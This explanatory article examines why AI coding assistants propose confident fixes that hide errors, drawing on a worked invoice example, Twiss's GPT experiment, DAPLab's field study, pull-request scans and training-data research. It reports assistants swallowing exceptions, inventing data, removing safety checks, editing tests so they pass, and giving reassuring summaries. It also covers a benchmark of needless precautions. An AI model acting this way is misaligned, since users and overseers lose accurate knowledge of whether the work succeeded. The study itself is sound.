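# Why AI coding assistants propose confident but harmful first fixes

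## What is a harmful fix, and how does an assistant come to propose one?

An AI coding assistant is a language model that proposes or makes changes to computer code. Some assistants work in a chat window, some in the programmer's editor, and some as agents, which also run commands on the programmer's machine. Users often ask for repairs by pasting an error message or describing what went wrong, and the assistant answers with a patch, a changed piece of code. Many of these patches are sound, but others only suppress the error message and leave the fault in place, and the assistant presents them as confidently as real repairs. Researchers disagree about how common such patches are and what causes them.

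### Exceptions and fallbacks

When an operation in a program fails, most modern programming languages raise an exception, a signal that the operation could not finish. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, gives simple examples such as dividing by zero or adding a number to a piece of text. If no part of the program handles the exception, the program crashes. Python then prints the type of the exception and a traceback, a list of the lines of code that led to the failure. The crash is unwelcome, but the traceback is usually the best clue to its cause.

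A programmer can also catch an exception. They put the risky operation under `try`, and use `except` to say what the program should do if the operation fails. The program then carries on. Often the `except` part holds a fallback, a substitute value or behaviour for the one that failed. OpenMV's *Handling errors*, a beginners' tutorial, gives a four-line example in which the program tries to turn some text into a whole number and, if that fails, sets the number to 0. Whether this is sensible depends on what the number is for.

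### A worked example

Suppose a small program adds up an invoice. Two items cost 20 and 30. The third, a lamp, costs 40, but its price is lost before the program adds the prices.

```python
def import_item(row):
    item = {"name": row["name"]}
    if row["price"].isdigit():
        item["price"] = int(row["price"])
    return item

def invoice_total(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total = total + item["price"]
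    return total
```

The first function reads one row of a supplier's file, and the second adds up the prices. In the file, somebody typed a space after the lamp's price. The check `isdigit` accepts only digits, so the first function leaves the price out without raising an error. The second function crashes when it looks for the missing price, and Python prints `KeyError: 'price'` along with the line that does the addition.

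Here is a fix that makes the message go away:

```python
    for item in items:
        try:
            total = total + item["price"]
        except KeyError:
            total = total + 0
```

The program now runs to the end and prints 50. That total is believable, but it is wrong by the price of a lamp. Programmers call it a silent failure when a program finishes with a wrong result and prints no warning.

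The correct fix is in the other function:

```python
def import_item(row):
    return {"name": row["name"], "price": int(row["price"])}
```

Python's `int` ignores spaces around a number, so the lamp gets its price back and the total is 90. If a row contains no number at all, the program now stops at the import, where the bad row is easy to find. The import step was the root cause, the fault that produced the error, while the addition was merely the place where the error appeared. (The original import step was itself a small case of error suppression. It dropped any price it could not read, without a word to anyone.)

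In real software, an error can appear much further from its cause. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, reproduces a bug report by one of the company's engineers. A program was supposed to retry a failed operation. The second and third attempts succeeded, but the program ended with a message that all three had failed. The root cause was in a build tool, which translates code before it runs. The translated code kept a record of the first failure and raised it again after a later success. The server logs also contained misleading warnings that were unrelated to the bug. A patch that caught the final error would have stopped the message but left the same defect in any similar loop.

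### From error message to patch

Suppose the user of the invoice program pastes the `KeyError` and asks for a fix. In a plain chat, the model receives little besides the pasted text. An agent adds more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for a programmer's own computer, builds its prompt. Before the user's request, the agent places general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the rules on permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The program's code enters the prompt later, when the model calls a tool that prints a file. Cursor's agent works similarly, but its prompt also includes information about recent files.

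The model then generates either a tool call or a closing message to the user. If it generates a tool call, the agent carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. For the invoice, a short route would be to print the file that contains the addition, wrap the addition in `try` and `except`, and run the program once. A longer route would be to search for the code that produces the items, open the import step and look at the supplier's file. The loop permits either route. It ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, and Bolin describes no requirement to run a test first. The message can also be a question, so the model could instead ask whether a missing price should count as zero.

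The user gets the changed code and a closing message, such as "The crash is fixed and the program now handles missing prices." A user who does not read code can judge the fix only by that message and by whether the program runs, which it does.

Running commands along the way gives the model limited protection, because commands can also fail silently. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a case from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, in which the agent had a sound idea and issued a command to edit the code. The command matched nothing in the file, so it changed nothing, but it still reported success. The agent took the unchanged behaviour as evidence against its idea, abandoned the idea and settled for a worse patch.

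### Plausible and correct patches

Software developers guard against bad patches with tests, which run part of a program on a known input and check the result. A patch that passes the available tests is called plausible, but it is correct only if it removes the root cause and keeps the rest of the intended behaviour. If the only test for the invoice program checks that it finishes without crashing, the harmful fix is plausible. A test that includes the stray space in the input and checks for a total of 90 would expose the harmful fix, but somebody has to think of writing that test.

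Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, showed how wide the gap between passing the tests and being correct can be. They re-examined three automatic repair systems, older than today's assistants, that tried many small changes and kept those that passed the tests. One of them, GenProg, had been reported to repair 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the tests didn't check the output, only that the program ended with the exit code for success.

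Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting something the program used to do, and some of the patches removed critical checks. Qi and colleagues then built a system, Kali, that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the three older systems had. When they reran GenProg with stronger tests on the defects it had got wrong, it produced no patches. A search that stops at the first change to pass a weak test will often stop at a deletion. These systems contained no language model, so the result cannot explain how an assistant behaves, but it does establish that error suppression can occur without one.

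### The main forms

The `try` and `except` in the invoice form a fairly narrow catch block, which reacts to one type of exception. Many are broader. A block that catches every type also catches mistakes the programmer didn't anticipate, such as a misspelt variable name, and Python's tutorial warns that it is easy "to mask a real programming error in this way". An empty catch block is worse still. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for defects, has a rule against these, and CodeQL's *Empty except* illustrates it with a program that tries to give up its special privileges, fails, and keeps running with them. The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code, gives one example of a catch block with no apparent purpose, which it blames on a language model. The code logs a missing field, raises an exception about it, catches that exception on the next line and does nothing.

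Some harmful fixes insert an invented default value, such as the zero in the invoice. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools. Its *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes a journal app with a button for an AI-written summary. The agent had put a placeholder where the access key for the outside service belonged, so every call to the service failed and the user got a stock sentence about having had a good day.

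A patch can also remove the check that raised the error. The head of Carrington Labs, which makes risk models for lenders, complained of this in an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted on the personal blog birdwatcher (2026). In his experience, recent models keep code from crashing by removing safety checks or producing fake output in the right format. A patch can similarly disable a warning or tamper with a test. If a test expects 90 and the program gives 50, one could find the missing price, but a patch can instead switch the test off or change the expected figure to 50.

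Finally, a fix may add something to the screen, such as a banner, a spinner or a "Retry" button, that doesn't disappear when it should. In another of DAPLab's examples, a request failed but the user kept seeing a "Generating…" message indefinitely, while the error was in a developer console that most users never open.

### When hiding an error is right

None of these forms is wrong in every setting. In 2004, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues argued for letting programs carry on after errors in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. Programs in the language C can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, which may crash them or let an attacker in. Rinard and colleagues built a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, that added code to check each memory access. The added code discarded the data from invalid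 writes and supplied invented values for invalid reads, much like the zero in the invoice. These values cycled through small whole numbers, using 0 and 1 most often because programs use them most.

This worked well for servers and mail programs. One test case was Pine, a mail reader that crashed at start-up if the mailbox held a message with a certain kind of sender field. Users could not read any mail until they edited the mailbox by hand. With the new compiler, Pine shortened the overlong field in the list of messages, where only its beginning was visible anyway, and showed it in full when the user opened the message.

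Rinard and colleagues attributed the success to "short error propagation distances", meaning that a mistake in handling one request has little effect on the next. They expected the technique to suit numerical programs less well, because there one error can spread through much of the result. They also thought it a poor fit for software still in development, where a crash does little harm and people who can fix the fault are nearby. Their compiler could log the errors it had passed over, but they conceded that hiding errors was a main goal of the work and would weaken the incentive to repair them. Developers might rely on the technique and take less care, a risk they called the bystander effect. One remedy they named was to ban the technique during development. Both limits apply to the invoice fix, because every price feeds into the total and the person asking for help is a developer trying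 to find the fault.

The Pine and invoice examples suggest that a change is harmful if it conceals information that someone needs. Nobody needed the end of a sender field that the list would not have displayed, but the customer, the accountant and the developer all need to know that a price is missing. If the invoice page fetches a company logo from another server and that server is down, the program should print the invoice without the logo, provided the page displays a notice to the user and the program logs the failure. Peters gave the general rule in *The Zen of Python* (2004), a list of maxims for the language: "Errors should never pass silently. Unless explicitly silenced."

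*AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, proposes a closely related property called "failure truthfulness", which a program has when its outputs "accurately represent its internal success or failure state". The two criteria give different results in some cases. Pine's shortened list harmed no one, but it would fail a strict reading of Parris's definition because nothing on the screen marked the cut. Parris allows that some code of this kind is intentional. His main example of code that lacks the property is a function that tries to save data, fails, writes a warning to the log and returns the status "ok". The warning is not enough, because whatever called the function proceeds as if the data were safe.

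So it matters who gets the information. If the assistant ends by telling the developer that missing prices now count as zero and that the import step is worth checking, the developer has the necessary information, at least that day, but the customer who receives the invoice a month later does not. A leftover banner has the opposite fault of showing a problem that is over, so the user can no longer tell from the screen whether anything is wrong.

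### The stages of training

The model acquires its tendencies in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and so picks up the patterns that are frequent there. Cursor took an existing pretrained model, Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on mostly code, and then briefly fine-tuned it on targeted coding tasks. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor's scores reflect correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with further rewards for style and communication and a length penalty that favours quick answers to easy requests. During pretraining, the model could learn to hide errors by imitating human-written code that hides them. It could also learn this during reinforcement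 learning if the scoring doesn't distinguish a plausible patch from a correct one.

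## How often do assistants hide errors, and are newer models worse?

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often assistants hide errors. That would require collecting a large number of real repair requests, checking every patch for suppressed failures, and doing the same for patches that people wrote. A small experiment suggests that newer models are worse, and a field study describes the behavior without giving rates. The larger counts come from public code and mostly measure related problems, such as missing checks or rejected fixes.

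### The missing column

Jamie Twiss, the head of Carrington Labs, believes that the core models stopped improving during 2025 and have since begun to get worse, and he sometimes goes back to older ones. He supported this complaint with an experiment, published in January 2026 in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, which hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises.

For the test, Twiss wrote two lines of Python. The first loads a table from a file. The second adds 1 to each number in a column called `index_value` and stores the results in a new column. The table has no `index_value` column, so Python stops with an error that names the missing column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, most of them variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked them to fix it, returning only finished code without commentary. He ran ten trials with each version.

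No change to the code can supply data that isn't there, so the best a model can do is refuse or write code that helps the user find the problem. Twiss classed an answer as helpful if it suggested that the column was probably missing, useless if it did little more than restate the question, and counterproductive if it did something like inventing data to avoid the error.

By his count, GPT-4 gave a useful answer all ten times. In three trials it ignored the ban on commentary and explained that the column was probably missing from the data. In six it kept the calculation and added code that either raised an error or filled the new column with an error message if the original column was missing. In the remaining trial it returned the original code. GPT-4.1 did arguably better. In nine of its ten trials it printed the table's columns, with a comment in the code suggesting that the user check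 whether the column was there.

GPT-5 made the error disappear every time by adding 1 to each row's index, a row number that the table software assigns automatically. The code runs and fills the new column with numbers, but they are unrelated to the data the programmer was trying to read. This is the same kind of mistake as the invented zero in the invoice program, but it is harder to spot.

Twiss repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude models and reports a similar trend. The older models more or less gave up, while the newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it. He suspects the cause is training on whether users accept the code.

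### How much the test can bear

Ten trials are enough to establish a difference on this one request. If GPT-5 gave the row-number answer only 70% of the time, ten in a row would come up in about 3% of such experiments. But repeating one request doesn't test others, and this one may be unusual. A column called `index_value` sounds like it might hold row numbers, and some programmers who typed that line would have meant the index. A model that makes this guess should still tell the user, but the guess is less absurd than it would be for a column called `price`, which has no obvious substitute in the table. A test with twenty differently named columns would show whether GPT-5 invents data in general or did so here because of the name.

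Twiss also graded the answers himself, and one grade looks generous. The GPT-4 answer that only returned the original code was useless by his own definition. Counting it as useless lowers GPT-4's score to nine out of ten, but the contrast with GPT-5 remains.

The ban on commentary is a more serious problem. Three of GPT-4's good answers were good because they broke the instruction. If newer models follow instructions more closely, they will give fewer such answers, and their judgement will seem worse on a test like this one. But GPT-4.1 obeyed the ban and still pointed the user to the missing column in a code comment, which is evidence that obedience isn't the full explanation. The instruction doesn't force a model to invent data, though it does rule out the easiest honest reply. Repeating the test without the ban would show whether newer models have worse judgement or just follow instructions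 more closely.

The result also doesn't readily apply to agents, because the models in Twiss's test had only the pasted text. An agent could have opened the file and printed the column names before changing anything.

Agents don't often ask questions, even when they are allowed to. In the real working sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code asked the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Agents rarely signalled that they were unsure, and users typically caught errors only by inspecting the output. Many turns need no question, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how often an agent guessed when it should have asked.

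### Unneeded precautions in 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Twiss's test on 2026 models. The nearest substitute, *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures a related habit, adding protection that a program doesn't need. It uses 200 pairs of tasks built from 50 open-source projects. In each pair, one task includes a fact, in the project or the request, that makes some precaution unnecessary. The other task is the same except that this fact is removed or reversed.

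For the invoice program, such a fact might be that the database refuses any item without a price, so a `try` around the addition serves no purpose. Luo and colleagues always stated the fact, as in "this is the final version", rather than giving an order such as "do not add checks", so the model had to infer that checks were unnecessary.

One study ran eight models inside Claude Code and Codex, 9,600 runs in all, and used another agent, calibrated against human judgements, to look for unneeded precautions. Even when the fact that made a precaution unnecessary was clearly visible, the models took such precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the configuration. Models that completed more tasks did not reliably take fewer unneeded precautions. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, these precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

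These percentages don't measure how often models hide errors. Only 50 of the 200 pairs concern failures that the evidence rules out, which is where a needless guard or fallback would typically turn up. The others cover actions like repeating checks that the project already runs automatically, testing more than the user asked for, or backing up a file the user has decided to delete. A needless guard may also raise a clear error rather than hide one. A needless fallback hides nothing until somebody changes the database so that prices can go missing, and then the invoices come out too low. So the study by Luo and colleagues supports a narrower point, that greater skill at completing tasks does not by itself stop a model from adding the wrong protection.

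### A field study of whole applications

DAPLab tested assistants on complete applications rather than single requests. Its researchers used Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit to build applications step by step, describing what they wanted in ordinary language. They recorded every failure, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted hundreds of them into nine classes.

Several of the classes cover problems a user can see, such as a calendar that lists its days in a single column instead of a grid, or a to-do list that loses its order when somebody moves an item. Others cover business rules, databases, outside services, security holes, duplicated code and confusion within large projects. In one business-rule failure, a shop was supposed to take 10% off any order above $40, but the agent applied the discount to each item above $40.

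The ninth class is error handling. DAPLab reports that agents "prioritize runnable code over correctness" and repeatedly suppressed errors instead of informing the user, as in the journal app with its stuck message. It also reports that agents failed more often as the number of files grew. They edited the wrong component, forgot to update related files after a change, or wrote from scratch what an existing library does.

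DAPLab gives no rates for either finding. Its results table marks which classes of failure appeared in which tool, but it doesn't count the failures or the opportunities for them. Readers therefore can't tell how often the agents hid errors, or how large a project has to be before failures multiply. The study has no human developers for comparison. Claude and Cline also ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the five tools don't represent five independent models, and all the results date from November 2025. The study does show that agents suppress errors in ordinary use, when nobody has set an impossible task to provoke it.

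### Counts from pull requests

Public code provides much larger samples. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. *AIDev* (2026) presents a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened in 116,211 projects. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred.

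Parris drew on this dataset for what is probably the most direct comparison of error suppression in AI-written and human-written code. He took 955 files from the agents' pull requests and 955 files from pull requests that showed no sign of AI involvement, and matched them by language and size. He then ran AIRA's scanner, which looks for fixed patterns and does not rely on a language model, over both sets. For a selection of the patterns, he reports these totals:

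| Pattern | Findings in AI files | Findings in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output with no sign of the problem | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur absence and failure | 30 | 32 |
| Safety rules that depend on the environment | 23 | 13 |

The AI files contained about 40% more suppressed exceptions. A smaller pilot, with 300 files in each set, had found almost the same ratio, 61 to 43. Parris's headline figure is higher, at 1.8 times as many serious findings, but it covers every pattern the scanner looks for. Fallbacks were about equally common in the two sets, which doesn't fit well with the idea that assistants generally write code that substitutes a value instead of crashing.

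Even the 40% figure warrants caution. Parris worked alone, using his own scanner to look for patterns he had chosen because he expected AI code to contain them. A few files can also change the totals substantially. In the pilot, one human-written TypeScript file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in its group. For Python, agents and people had about the same rate of serious findings in the pilot, but the agents' rate was more than twice the human rate in the larger comparison.

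Matching files by language and length also doesn't account for what the code does. If agents work more often on networking code, where operations frequently fail, their files will have more catch blocks to begin with, and so more bad ones. Counting bad catch blocks as a share of all catch blocks would correct for this.

It is also unclear how often the scanner is right. Parris asked a language model to apply the same checks to three files. For two of them, the model marked as passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed, seven for one file and eight for the other. He concludes that language models overlook concealed failures just as they produce them. But the model would also have disagreed with the scanner if the scanner had flagged sound code, and only a programmer who read the files could determine which explanation is correct.

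Bug fixes are closer to the situation of a user with an error message. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that had been merged into Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a widely used code scanner, on each project before and after the fix to find problems the fix had introduced. Nearly 16% of the fixes added at least one. The most frequent were maintenance problems, such as duplicated text, functions too complicated to follow and unused parameters. Outright bugs were rarer, and the most common was a function call with the wrong number of arguments.

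Exception handling does not appear among the three most broken rules for any type of problem. This is only weak evidence against the idea that agents' fixes contain many swallowed exceptions. The third most broken maintainability rule had 114 violations, so a rule about exceptions could have had 113 and still missed the list. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human fixes for comparison.

If a fix contains a bad catch block, the project's tests will probably not expose it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 agent pull requests and finds that error handling is the code tests most consistently miss, with miss rates of up to 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. A block that hides errors only causes trouble when an error occurs, and most of these tests never trigger one. The figures do not show that the untested code is bad.

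Rejection rates are an unreliable measure of how often agents propose bad fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes (46%) by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Merged fixes are not necessarily good either, since other research it cites found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests.

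Later changes to the code may be more informative. Rahman and Shihab (2026) found that developers change agent-written code less often than human-written code. The changes they do make to agent-written code are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, which is not true of human-written code. This is consistent with faults that stay hidden for a while, but equally consistent with ordinary bugs.

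### Too many checks or too few?

One widely available figure on error handling has circulated in two contradictory versions. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* described AI-generated pull requests as "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions". Taken literally, this would mean that AI code checks for errors more often than human code, yet the sentence appears in a list of problems.

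The Stack Overflow wording is almost certainly a mistake. The post came from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review and sponsored the article, and the company's earlier summary reports the opposite. In CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), gaps in error handling are nearly twice as common in AI pull requests, which often lack checks for missing values, early exits from a function and thorough exception logic. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also describes gaps that nearly doubled.

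CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. It acknowledges that it could not confirm that the 150 were written only by people. Any AI code among them would probably make the measured difference too small. Counting problems per pull request may have made the difference too large, because a long pull request has room for more problems than a short one. When Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code changed, most of the differences between agents disappeared. CodeRabbit releases the full *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report* only to people who fill in a form, which makes its categories harder to check.

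Even a perfect measurement of missing error handling would not measure error suppression, which is a different fault and in some ways the opposite one. Code that lacks a check often crashes, which makes the problem visible. The original invoice program added up prices without checking that each item had one. CodeRabbit would presumably count that as a gap in error handling, but the missing check is also why anybody noticed that the import step was losing data.

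CodeRabbit found too little error handling, Parris found too many suppressed exceptions, and Luo and colleagues found protection where none was needed. These findings can all be right, because an assistant may leave out the check where a supplier's file enters the program and then wrap a `try` around a later calculation. The total amount of error handling in AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how much of it conceals failures.

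### Whether newer models are worse

The pull request data can't show whether newer models are worse. The dataset behind most of the counts dates from 2025, and the studies group pull requests by agent, such as Copilot or Codex, rather than by the model the agent was using. Luo and colleagues compared models by strength rather than age.

The remaining evidence is Twiss's experiment and people's impressions, and the impressions conflict. Twiss saw a decline, but *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler, describes an important advance in November 2025, which it credits mainly to Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The article quotes the programmer Simon Willison on a moment when "suddenly a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". It also describes a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

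These observers may have been looking at different things. A model can solve harder problems than its predecessor and still make something up when a problem has no solution, and Twiss tested only problems without solutions. Neither side's working experience can show how often assistants hide errors, because people remember the fixes that impressed them or wasted their afternoon.

The available evidence does not establish whether models have become more or less likely to hide errors from one generation to the next. The evidence that they have become more likely to do so is a measured difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on one request, and an excess of suppressed exceptions that one man's scanner found in agents' code from 2025. The reports of improvement are also inconclusive. A proper test would give several generations of models the same varied set of repairs, some of them impossible, with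 and without the ban on commentary, and the graders would not know which model had written each answer.

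## Do models copy the habit from existing code?

Programmers were hiding errors long before language models existed, and models learn to program largely from published code. The simplest explanation for harmful fixes is therefore that models imitate this code. Experiments partly support this explanation, because models write fewer faults of a given kind when those faults are removed from their training code. But the main experiments did not cover swallowed exceptions. Imitation also explains why assistants hide errors at all much better than it explains why newer assistants might do so more often.

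### From frequent to likely

A language model generates code one token (a word, a symbol or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and pretraining raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the blocks in the training code that open with `except Exception:` contain only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, and the other 40% raise the error again. A well-trained model would then give `pass` a probability of about 60% after that opening line.

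Its answers may be more lopsided than that. Most systems have a temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets the weight p^(1/T), which is then divided by the total weight to give its new probability. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, `pass` gets 0.6² = 0.36 against 0.4² = 0.16, or about 69%. Close to zero, the model writes `pass` almost every time, so a habit that only a modest majority of programmers share can become the model's standard answer.

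The probabilities also depend on everything earlier in the prompt. A traceback followed by "please fix this" looks more like a programming forum question than finished software. *Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online taxonomy of faults in AI-written code, puts much of the blame on Stack Overflow. Somebody asks how to stop a script from crashing on bad input, someone else suggests wrapping the line in `try` and `pass`, and readers vote for the answer because the script stops crashing. This explanation is plausible, but the entry doesn't give a count of such answers.

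### What people write

A workaround usually takes less knowledge than a repair. Repairing the invoice program meant tracing the missing price back to the import step. According to *Try: Except: Pass* (2014), a programmer's blog post, the programmer tends to commit the workaround because it works and move on, and the try/except block later hides new mistakes in the function it surrounds. CodeQL's more charitable explanation for some empty blocks is that the programmer meant to handle the error but never wrote the code.

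Finished code may also make workarounds look more common than they are. The harmful invoice fix leaves a visible record of an error and a response to it. The correct fix leaves `int(row["price"])`, with no sign that there was ever a bug. A model trained on finished files therefore gets many examples of suppressed errors and few recognisable repairs, even if programmers make repairs more often. Version histories, which store each change with a message, would show both kinds of fix.

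Well-run projects have catch-all blocks too. Augustin, in *Audit bare except clauses*, counted ten in Django, a popular framework for building websites, and asked the project to review them. Some catch-all blocks are justified. When Python's developers discussed changing those in their own code, Hettinger (2014), in *Replace "except: pass" by "except Exception: pass"*, pointed out that Python's bundled editor, IDLE, has to catch everything in places so that a user's program can exit without closing the editor too.

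These are anecdotes. Parris's comparison gives the closest thing to a human base rate, about one suppressed exception for every five files. An assistant that only imitated people would match that rate, so imitation alone doesn't explain the excess in the agents' files. A low temperature, later training, or a difference in the kind of code the agents were writing might explain it. A better measure than the rate per file would be the share of error reports that programmers answer by suppressing the error, but counting catch blocks doesn't measure that share.

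### Known faults in the training data

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) audited The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models. The full dataset contains about 583 million file versions, and a smaller, filtered one contains 87 million. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the file versions in World of Code, an archive of the change history of nearly all public projects, to see whether anyone had later changed them. If the message attached to a change contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", they counted the earlier version as faulty.

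In the full dataset, 17.3% of the file versions had a newer version, and about 17.3% of those had received a fix, so a fix was publicly available for about 3% of the dataset. In the filtered dataset, the share was about 1.5%, or 1.3 million file versions, and nearly 20,000 file versions had a newer version that addressed a publicly catalogued security vulnerability. The median date of the updates was June 2020, although the dataset dates from 2024.

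The search covered all public projects because programmers copy files freely and may fix a fault in one copy but not in another. *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, an opinion article, describes the finding as though every fix was in the same repository as the fault, which the audit did not establish.

The keyword method is rough. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 supposed fixes by hand, and three were not clearly fixes. The method is also weak on error suppression, because a programmer who wraps a failing line in `try` and `pass` may well describe the change as "fix crash". The audit would then count the crashing version as faulty and the silent one as its repair. Replacing old versions with new ones, as Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend, would in that case add a swallowed exception to the dataset. They also did not train a model on the data, and they acknowledge that they are assuming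 it affects a model's output.

### Training on cleaned code

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested that assumption for a range of faults. They took 4.4 million Python functions, each with a short description, from the first version of The Stack and scanned them with Semgrep for 686 patterns of bad code. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. The researchers then further trained two copies of a small pretrained DeepSeek-Coder model, one on all the functions and the other on a set without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote a new function for each of the same 551,641 descriptions.

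Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the copy with the cleaned data. In one pair, both copies wrote a working function to scramble an identifier, but the first used MD5, a method with known security weaknesses, and the second used SHA-256. The cleaning did not measurably reduce ability, as the copies solved 51% and 50% of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small programming problems. Semgrep also seems to have been reliable, since nearly 98% of 400 flagged faults proved real when checked manually.

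Both copies started from the same model and had nearly the same training, so the data is the obvious explanation for the difference. But the faults that Improta and colleagues name do not include swallowed exceptions. The closest are making a web request, or running another program, without checking whether it failed. These also let a failure pass unnoticed, but they do so by leaving code out, whereas swallowing an exception takes extra code. A scanner can easily find empty catch blocks, so the same cleaning would probably reduce them. Invented default values would be harder to remove, because a zero that hides a missing price looks the same as a real price of zero.

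A model can develop a bad habit that its training data hardly contains. The copy trained on the full data often left out the parentheses that make a method run, or wrote an `if` whose two branches did the same thing. Both mistakes are rare in the human-written functions. Largely because of them, maintainability problems made up 65% of the faults in this copy's output, compared with about 20% in its training data. Error suppression could partly be such a habit.

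### Repeating old bugs

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce known bugs when completing single lines of code. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, cut each file off just before the faulty line and asked seven models to continue. They compared each model's next line with the original bug and its correction. In one example, a program needed an iterator, which steps through data, for each of two objects called `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer had mistakenly used `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

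On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug, and the rest resembled neither. Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but the counts in their results table give about 40%. The share of identical lines ranged from 15% for Gemma to 83% for GPT-4o.

A model could produce the same buggy line as a programmer without having memorised it, because the line was natural enough for the programmer to write. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemma on a second dataset, with bugs from late 2021 to 2023 that were less likely to be in the training data. Exact copies made up only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines in this dataset and 19% of Gemma's, which was slightly higher than Gemma's share in the first. The two datasets contain different code, so the comparison is loose, but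 it suggests that about a fifth of buggy lines match the original without any memorisation. Most of GPT-4o's exact copies in the first dataset were probably memorised.

GPT-4o also reproduced the faulty line exactly in 152 cases and the corrected line exactly in 151. If it had memorised both versions, knowing the correction did little to stop it from repeating the bug. Reasoning at length didn't help much either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, wrote 192 lines closer to the correction and 178 closer to the bug.

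In a repair request, unlike in this test, the user tells the model that something is wrong. Guo and colleagues gave the models no error message and no hint that the next line had a history of bugs. They also measured similarity by comparing characters, without running any code, so a line that resembles the bug may still work. Their results are better evidence of how models retain faults than of how they respond when a user reports one.

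### Imitation within a session

A model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt, without any training. If the prompt includes a file with five catch blocks that do nothing, the model is more likely to write a sixth. *In-line assistance* (2023), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that assistants in the editor added snippets from open files to the prompt, whether the code was good or bad. After a team adopted a new way of connecting the parts of its program, the assistant kept suggesting the old one, which was still used throughout the codebase. The memo calls this a "poisoned context". Its evidence is what developers noticed, not an experiment.

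Today's agents open files themselves, so they may read bad examples that the programmer never had on screen. Copying the surrounding style is normally good because teams want consistent code. But in a project that swallows exceptions everywhere, an agent can reasonably infer that swallowing them is the house style. Once the team merges the agent's patch, the new code can serve as an example in the next session. This feedback can begin the same day, without training a new model.

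*Swallowed Exceptions* argues that such feedback is already happening, and cites three Python projects written with AI. An audit of hermes-agent found eight start-up steps that ignored every failure. One loads the agent's long-term memory, which is marked as optional in a comment. Continuing without memory makes sense if the user never set one up, but the code also continues if the memory is broken. A better version would log a warning if the settings file exists but the memory fails to load.

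The other two projects are larger cases. In marianne-ai-compose, an audit found 125 instances in 49 files, although the project had a written rule, "NEVER silence errors without explanation." The pollypm project had 1,066, including 278 in one user-interface file. Nearly all of the 1,066 carried a comment that switches off an automatic warning against this pattern.

The entry takes these counts second-hand from GitHub issue reports, and its public version omits the detailed notes on each case. According to the entry, people rarely write such code at this density, but it gives neither the size of the projects nor a comparable figure for code written by people. People do write such code. The entry mentions more than 40 issues about swallowed exceptions in Home Assistant, a home-automation project, most or all of them in code that volunteers had contributed over a long period.

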